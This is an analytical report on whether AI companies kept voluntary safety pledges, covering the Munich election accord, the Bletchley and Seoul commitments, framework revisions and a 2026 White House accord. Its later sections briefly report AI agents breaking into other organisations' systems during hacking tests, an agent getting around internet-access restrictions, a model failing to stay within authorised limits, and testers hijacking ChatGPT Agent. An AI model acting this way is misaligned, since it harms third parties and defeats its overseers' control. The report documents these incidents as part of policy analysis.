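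Nobody appears to have repeated the full scoring since, so the results describe conduct only up to the end of 2024, and companies may now disclose more or less than they did. Anthropic's score is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it has since replaced. Some of the judgments were out of date even then, because the study lists Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship although Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier that year.

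### The Munich election accord

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies announced an accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting that many heads of state and government attend. They promised "reasonable precautions" against AI content made to deceive voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Such content had recently appeared in Slovakia, where fake audio of a leading candidate circulated two days before the election, and in New Hampshire, where voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them to stay home from the primary.

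Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists the accord's first 20 signatories. Ten of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also signed the White House commitments. The others included social media platforms such as TikTok and X, the chip designer Arm and the security company McAfee. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists the eight promises in the 2024 Munich accord. Companies promised to develop tools such as watermarks, check their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it, for example with labels. They also promised to work with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public. The accord included no agreed measures of progress and no way for outsiders to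 audit the companies. Three months after companies signed it, policymakers and researchers told CyberScoop that they had not seen enough concrete action.

### The Brennan Center's assessment

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, looked at three opportunities companies had to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner wrote to signatories in May 2024, and about 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half accepted an invitation to publish an update on the accord's website that September. The Brennan Center wrote to all 27 companies in December, and 12 (44%) answered. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

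The reports covered an average of 66% of the eight promises, or about five. Based on each company's report, the Brennan Center rated each promise as met, partly met, or not met, and used the last rating also when the report gave no information. The final table used each company's best rating from the three occasions. The Brennan Center marked promises that did not suit a company's products as not applicable, which avoids the default points that raised some White House scores.

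The ratings measure how well companies described their work, and the Brennan Center did not check whether any of the claims were true. Google told Warner that it had put election information panels on several services, invested €25 million in media literacy programmes and supported a fund for fact-checkers. This earned it a full rating for public education. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, which earned it a partial rating for the same promise.

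The Brennan Center gave its lowest rating when a company had not reported on a promise, which does not show that the company broke it. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, 65.5% of these ratings came from companies that submitted no report and 34.5% from reports that left out a promise. Anthropic, for example, told Warner about seven of the eight promises and got the lowest rating for the eighth, public education, because it did not mention it. Failing to report still counts against a company more here than it usually does under the White House commitments, because the Munich signatories had promised transparency to the public.

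Some companies gave little detail in the published emails. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon 12 days after the deadline, described safety testing and invisible watermarks in the company's image and video models but did not mention elections. Arm sent a short statement about its work on standards for tracing the origin of digital content. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied within hours and referred the Brennan Center to an update it had published in October.

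Google gave more detail. It had restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, and it required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election advertisements. The Brennan Center had also asked companies about the White House commitments they signed, and Google addressed each commitment in its reply. On protecting model weights, it described its general security framework and a new industry coalition but did not say whether it had an insider threat programme. Companies' answers to direct questions can therefore leave the same gaps as their public documents.

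The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. That does not show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it. Some of the companies' measures, such as Google's limits on Gemini, could plausibly have helped, but the reports contain no figures on how often these measures stopped anything.

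The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. This would avoid a weakness of the 1998 clothing agreement, under which each company chose and paid its own monitors.

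## Did AI companies keep their Bletchley and Seoul pledges?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge of 2024 have published the safety framework it required, eleven of them by about the deadline. But the frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion over when to stop developing or deploying a model, and companies have since weakened many of the promises in them. The Bletchley pledge of 2023, to let governments test new models before release, was so vague that nobody can calculate how often companies kept it. Several leading developers reportedly gave the British government no early access at first, but governments have since tested a number of major models before release.

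### What companies agreed at Bletchley

In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, by announcing a plan for governments to help test AI models before and after release. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), he called the plan a "historic agreement" and said that until then only the developers of AI models had tested them.

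The agreed text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. It lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI alongside governments as participants who "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. It does not specify how early governments would receive a model, what access their testers would have or what a company would do if the testers found a fault. It gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which does not clearly entitle British officials to test an American model.

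A week later, ministers gave Parliament a firmer account, saying that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and welcoming their commitments to allow testing before release (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This is good evidence that the companies promised something, but the text of those commitments does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check the companies' conduct against it.

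### Who gave access in 2024?

Three months after the summit, the basic terms of the British tests were still unsettled. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) cites a *Financial Times* report that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the government's new AI Safety Institute found a fault.

That spring, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the institute early access. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Google DeepMind had shared a model before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as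 an American company, it should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and product delays.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also stated in *Safety first?* (May 2024) that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access that the British government's AI Security Institute had requested. *Safety first?* cited recent press reports, so it is not clearly independent confirmation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, the institute's first published test results covered models that were already public, which is consistent with the press reports. But the institute could have tested other models early and kept the results confidential.

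Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. One suspected that the companies had never made a specific commitment. Another thought they had probably made an informal agreement and violated its spirit, and pointed out that none of them had denied this when journalists asked. The ministers' account to Parliament makes an informal agreement more likely, but the published statement is too loosely worded to show that the companies broke a promise.

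Early access also has limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that testers usually had to send prompts to a model through an online interface and could not examine its training data. A company might also change the model after the tests, and the results might then barely apply to the product people use. Britain's AI Safety Institute had no power to block a release, whatever it found.

### Government testing since late 2024

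Access then improved. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By November, the British institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many of those tests came before release and how many models the institute had asked for.

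Testers got deeper access in 2025. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes tests of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer. American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers received versions of the models that would not refuse harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored for misuse. They found more than a dozen weaknesses. This access went far beyond what the Bletchley statement asked for, but it is evidence about only one company.

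In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the American government early access to their most advanced models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials drew up a framework for these reviews and discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August. Participation is voluntary. Forlini writes that the government would get access "up to 30 days" before release, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says at least 30 days. A company that handed over a model two days before release would satisfy only the first version. SiliconANGLE adds that the reviews will reportedly cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

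The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose who took part. The public's chance of noticing a breach is therefore close to zero, which is p in the condition for keeping a pledge, C ≤ pL + dK. Officials would know if a company stayed away, so the threat of regulation (dK) could still persuade companies to take part.

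That threat was unusually visible in 2026. In June, the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before making them available again. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early. Both companies knew what had just happened to Anthropic, so their cooperation is weak evidence that the Bletchley pledge influenced them.

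OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also submitted its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for review. The British institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and *The Next Web* reported the results in September. So at least some of the companies with the most capable models now do roughly what Sunak announced in 2023.

### How many companies published a safety framework?

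Sixteen companies made a much clearer promise in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them and describe what it would do if it could not.

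Four more companies joined later. The UK government added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, tracks the results. Its early list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven frameworks, all apparently published by the time of the summit. xAI's was only a draft, dated the day the summit opened, and the final version followed in August. Nvidia had published a twelfth framework by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) appeared. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve developers in September 2026.

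Eight signatories are therefore missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six of them: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these two separately and counts neither document as the kind of framework promised at Seoul.

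| How the promise is counted | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the Paris summit, without xAI's draft | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Published by the Paris summit, with xAI's draft | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Published by September 2026 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Same, original sixteen signatories only | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Same, leaving out IBM and Samsung | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Same, accepting IBM's and Samsung's documents | 14 of 20 | 70% |
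| Same, leaving out the three Chinese signatories | 12 of 17 | 71% |

The fairest measure of delivery is 50% or 55%, because the promise had a deadline. The higher figures help answer other questions, such as whether late joiners did worse. Two of the four late joiners (Magic and Nvidia) have published a framework, compared with ten of the original sixteen companies, so the difference is small.

The commitments required every signatory to publish a framework. Some of the missing companies could argue that they have nothing to put in one, because the commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Inflection, for example, may not have built such a model since most of its staff left for Microsoft. But a company with no frontier model could have published a short framework that explained this.

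Chinese companies beyond the three signatories have also made safety promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate pledge from December 2024, in which 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments, so the count of twenty leaves out two important developers.

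The pledge had little to do with at least three of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version days before the Seoul summit. The deadline probably mattered for others, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025.

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline while committing to very little in its framework, so Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

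The table shows the overall grades beside METR's check of three elements that the Seoul text calls for.

| Company | Grade | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
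| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

By the stricter standard of including all three elements, only six of the twenty signatories (30%) had published the frameworks they promised by December 2025. METR was describing common features, not judging compliance, so a company might dispute how METR classified its framework. Stelling and colleagues say that xAI's final framework dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft.

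The median grade was 18%. The researchers graded how much each framework promised and how clearly, not whether companies kept their promises. They chose a demanding standard on purpose and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To show what was already feasible, they combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 60% and 10% on two criteria and another scored 20% and 50%, each would average 35%, but a company that copied the better answer each time would score 55%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

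Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" often had no measurable definition. This conflicts with the Seoul text, under which it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

The ranking is less reliable than the overall findings. Other organisations place Google DeepMind well above Meta because they also consider research and safety reports, while Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

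### Safety reports that came late

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 raised the question of what this promise required. Google made the model available to the public as "experimental" without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later and more detail after that.

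In August about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. They argued that calling a model experimental made no difference if the public could use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including by the British institute.

The Seoul text supports Google's position on timing. It requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model but sets no date for publishing the results, so a company could delay a report for a year without breaking its pledge. But the critics have the better argument about the pledge's purpose, since outsiders cannot act on a warning that arrives after a model is in wide use.

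xAI went further. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, which came out the following month, no longer contained them.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs, which gave twelve pairs of successive versions to compare. For each pair, Zhu matched the commitments in the older version to their counterparts in the newer one. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or whether the company "must" or only "may" act.

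The study covers 710 commitments, including new ones. Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, 230 (about 43%) were weakened, removed or moved out of the framework, and a similar share did not change materially. Those 230 make up 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments. Companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, that 75% falls to 48%, but a new reporting duty may be a poor replacement for a promise to stop.

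The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly and give reasons. Zhu therefore checked whether a reader of the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each change. On the strict standard, companies failed to identify 64% of material changes clearly. On the lenient standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment that changed, they failed for 30%. Companies failed the strict standard for 70% of changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

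Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version of its safety framework referred only to "historical rates", which is harder to measure. The company still described the thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the new version. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but later replaced this with a clause that left third-party testing to its discretion. It left the change out of its twelve-item changelog.

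xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is the clearest departure from the Seoul promise to explain changes. Zhu left xAI out of the 64% and 30% for this reason. Counting all 88 of its material changes as unexplained would raise the figures to 71% and 43%. Anthropic, on the other hand, published a marked-up text showing every edit for five of its revisions, and Zhu left those out too.

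The coding has a serious limitation. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Zhu later re-examined entries where repeat runs of the model gave different results, but no other person coded the texts independently. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction, but their agreement scores on whether the company had announced the change were 0.59 and 0.60. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

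In that sample, the two models classified 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. But all the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and might share the same blind spots, including about Anthropic's own policy.

### Does Anthropic's revision conflict with the Seoul text?

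At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a group of developers pledged to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, rather than strengthening their safety promises. These aims are useful but do not concern severe risks, and there appears to be no public count yet of what the companies have done.

Days later, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. The revision was the largest in Zhu's study, with 86 material changes. Zhu found that 56 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, affecting 81% of the 69 commitments in the old version. Four changes strengthened a commitment, and 26 were additions.

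The most important change was to Anthropic's pledge to pause development of a model if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In explaining the change, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular risk reports and a safety roadmap.

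The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also means that Anthropic's promise is weakest under intense competition, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The explanation was also incomplete. Zhu found that it did not mention that Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also left out that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits to another document.

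In the Seoul text, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The clause has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so on a plain reading the new policy conflicts with it.

Anthropic has two possible defences. First, the text allows companies' approaches to change, including their approach to this clause, if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did. Second, companies set their own thresholds and may consider "other relevant risk factors", so a company could define intolerable risk as the risk its model adds to that already posed by rival models. Anthropic is not alone in considering rivals, since Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

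These defences make it hard to prove a breach of the text, but accepting them would leave very little of the promise, because a company could drop the duty to stop whenever it wanted by explaining why. The revision also changes what Anthropic says it would do. Anthropic would fail to deliver on the pledge if it developed or released a model whose risks it knew to be above its thresholds.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

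OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in 2026. During a test of hacking ability in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations three times, as Forlini reported. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

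In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions were probably expensive, and they are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop. The withheld release is closest to what the Seoul text requires, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework. The summer pauses fit the text less well, because thresholds are meant to make a developer act before harm occurs, and these pauses came after the agents had attacked another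 company.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra was a better test of the framework itself. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold for hacking, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold appears to have changed what OpenAI did, although OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

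It is less clear that the Seoul pledge caused any of this. OpenAI already had a framework before the summit, and by September 2026 a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating the company. The pauses weaken Anthropic's argument a little, since OpenAI stopped important work without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But OpenAI could expect to resume within weeks or months, while the Seoul text could require a company to give up a model altogether, which would be a much greater loss.

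## Will the 2026 White House accord be kept?

The six companies that signed the White House accord on AI will probably meet most of its first deadlines. The steps due by the end of January 2027 require little of the companies, some of which had already taken or promised several of them. But a company could take every step without making its models safer, and outsiders may never learn what its auditor finds. As of early December 2026, neither deadline had passed.

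### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

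The accord has four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It looks at areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure its models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
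- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which is clear enough to count as a promise. The rest of the text is less firm, and AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* criticises the accord for using "should" throughout its 308 words.

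Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea began with Zuckerberg. The week before the signing, he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

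Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but did not sign it. AMD's chief executive and two Palantir executives did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter more because both companies develop their own advanced models.

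### Four weeks to hire an auditor

The September text had no deadlines. Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee is to meet to review the company's compliance with the accord.

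The promise about the board committee meeting is the weakest. In a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia (2026), the White House is quoted as saying that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by the end of January. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the meeting as a requirement. Under the White House's wording, a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would still have kept its promise.

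The promise about controls is also easier to keep than it sounds. The White House statement refers to "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls", according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A company could announce in December that its controls will be ready in 2029 and still meet the deadline. That would be hard to reconcile with the September accord, in which the companies committed to the controls themselves, not just to a plan for them.

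### The accord feature by feature

| Feature | Does the accord have it? | Evidence from earlier pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Partly. The steps are clear, but "robust" and "minimum" have no definition | Researchers scoring the 2023 White House pledges initially disagreed on 24% of judgments |
| Dated | Yes, since December, for the first steps | Half of the Seoul signatories published a final safety framework on time |
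| New | Mostly not | 91% of signatories to England's trans fat pledge had already acted or begun to |
| Independently audited | Yes, but without rules for the audit | Outside certification had no clear effect on pollution or accidents at American chemical plants |
| Published | Only the roadmap | The Bangladesh Accord published its inspection reports, and factories repaired about 85% of hazards |
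| Sanctioned | No | Farmers who broke the Amazon soy rules lost buyers, and clearing fell by 35% in areas at risk |
| Broad in coverage | Partly. Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside it | The firms in 33/50 were few but produced most of the targeted pollution |

The six companies' own record is more relevant than most of these comparisons. All six signed the Seoul pledge of 2024, and four published a final safety framework on time. That is better than the 50% rate for all Seoul signatories, but it suggests one or two companies could miss a date in the accord. Companies also later weakened many of their frameworks, so a standard that exists in January may not last.

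The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form or had previously committed to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had said earlier in September that they would bring in outside evaluators. If they do so by 31 December, they will keep both that promise and the accord's, but the accord will deserve little of the credit. AI Central claims that every signatory already operates all four layers, but gives no company-by-company evidence. The accord could change more at xAI and Nvidia, whose safety frameworks had the lowest grades among the six.

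It is also unclear whether the six companies will share the minimum standards due in January or each write their own. Common standards would be easier to check, but the least willing company could keep them low. Separate standards could be stricter at some companies but require almost nothing at others.

### Who picks the auditor?

The accord does not name auditors or define what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. There is no common, government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company will therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as clothing companies did under the 1998 agreement.

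The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover two jobs. A certification firm would typically check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. A research group such as METR tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A company with a dangerous model could pass the certification firm's check if its procedures were excellent, much as a chemical plant could be certified despite high emissions. The research group's tests might reveal the danger but not that nobody had told the board about it.

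Some auditors want the government to set rules for them. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects careful firms from those that undercut them with poor work. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, addresses who audits the auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole". Both have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms. But their concern is reasonable, because a company free to choose its auditor can choose a lenient one.

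Most of the specialist evaluators are small non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An evaluator paid by a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Relying on donors also has problems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

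Auditors also need staff to speak freely. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The accord has no rule on what employees may tell an auditor, and such a rule would have made the dispute easier to settle.

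The companies have not promised to publish what the auditors find, so the public would have to trust the board committee's judgment without seeing the evidence. The committee, which receives the reports, is supposed to be independent, but the accord does not define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him. A committee could still be useful there, since directors who had received a written warning would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

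### Would the government respond to a breach?

The White House has been reluctant to impose even mild rules. On 21 May 2026 it cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on voluntary government reviews of new models. The anonymous blog post *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026) attributes the cancellation to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who reportedly warned the president about the plan. Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity the following month, and its reviews were also voluntary. If the account is accurate, one adviser's objection was enough to delay a voluntary measure.

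Company executives have lobbied the president directly. In August Zuckerberg told Trump by phone that he opposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, according to a Politico report summarised in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. FINRA is a non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI would have combined industry self-regulation with penalties. The accord, which Zuckerberg drafted about a month later, relies on self-regulation and includes no penalties.

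The threat of regulation therefore affects the signatories differently. Meta wants to avoid a regulator, so it has a reason to make the accord look successful. Anthropic and OpenAI called for binding federal rules in September, so new rules would punish them less. In the condition C ≤ pL + dK, K is large for Meta and may be small or negative for the other two. AI Central says all the signatories had demanded binding federal oversight, but Zuckerberg's call to Trump suggests otherwise.

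Officials have nevertheless set up some supervision. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and he and the National Cyber Director lead its working group on the accord. Another member will build a system for companies to report security breaches and other problems. The leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but according to Bloomberg, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

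The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The accord's second deadline falls 12 days earlier, so companies have a good reason to show progress by the end of January. This incentive may weaken once the task force has finished.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about incidents involving AI agents and how they contained them, and the agency plans to demand testimony from executives and from METR. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, so it could pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but a company that announced nothing would be harder to pursue. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead the task force, so he should know what the companies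 promised, but he has accused AI developers of using their safety campaign to keep out competitors.

The government could also use its buying power. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to use eight AI companies' systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials could make an independent audit a condition of such contracts, as the soy traders made not clearing land a condition of buying a farmer's crop. The accord has no such condition. But the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June showed that the government can act against a developer without a new law.

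### Laws that cover some of the same ground

Some of what the accord covers is already law in the European Union and some US states. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover since August 2026. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the accord's first deadline. Illinois has also adopted duties that overlap with the accord.

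These laws make companies more likely to keep the accord, but they also make its effect harder to measure. A company that publishes a roadmap in December may be doing so mainly to prepare for New York's law. The same problem arose with 33/50, when companies may have been preparing for the coming air pollution rules.

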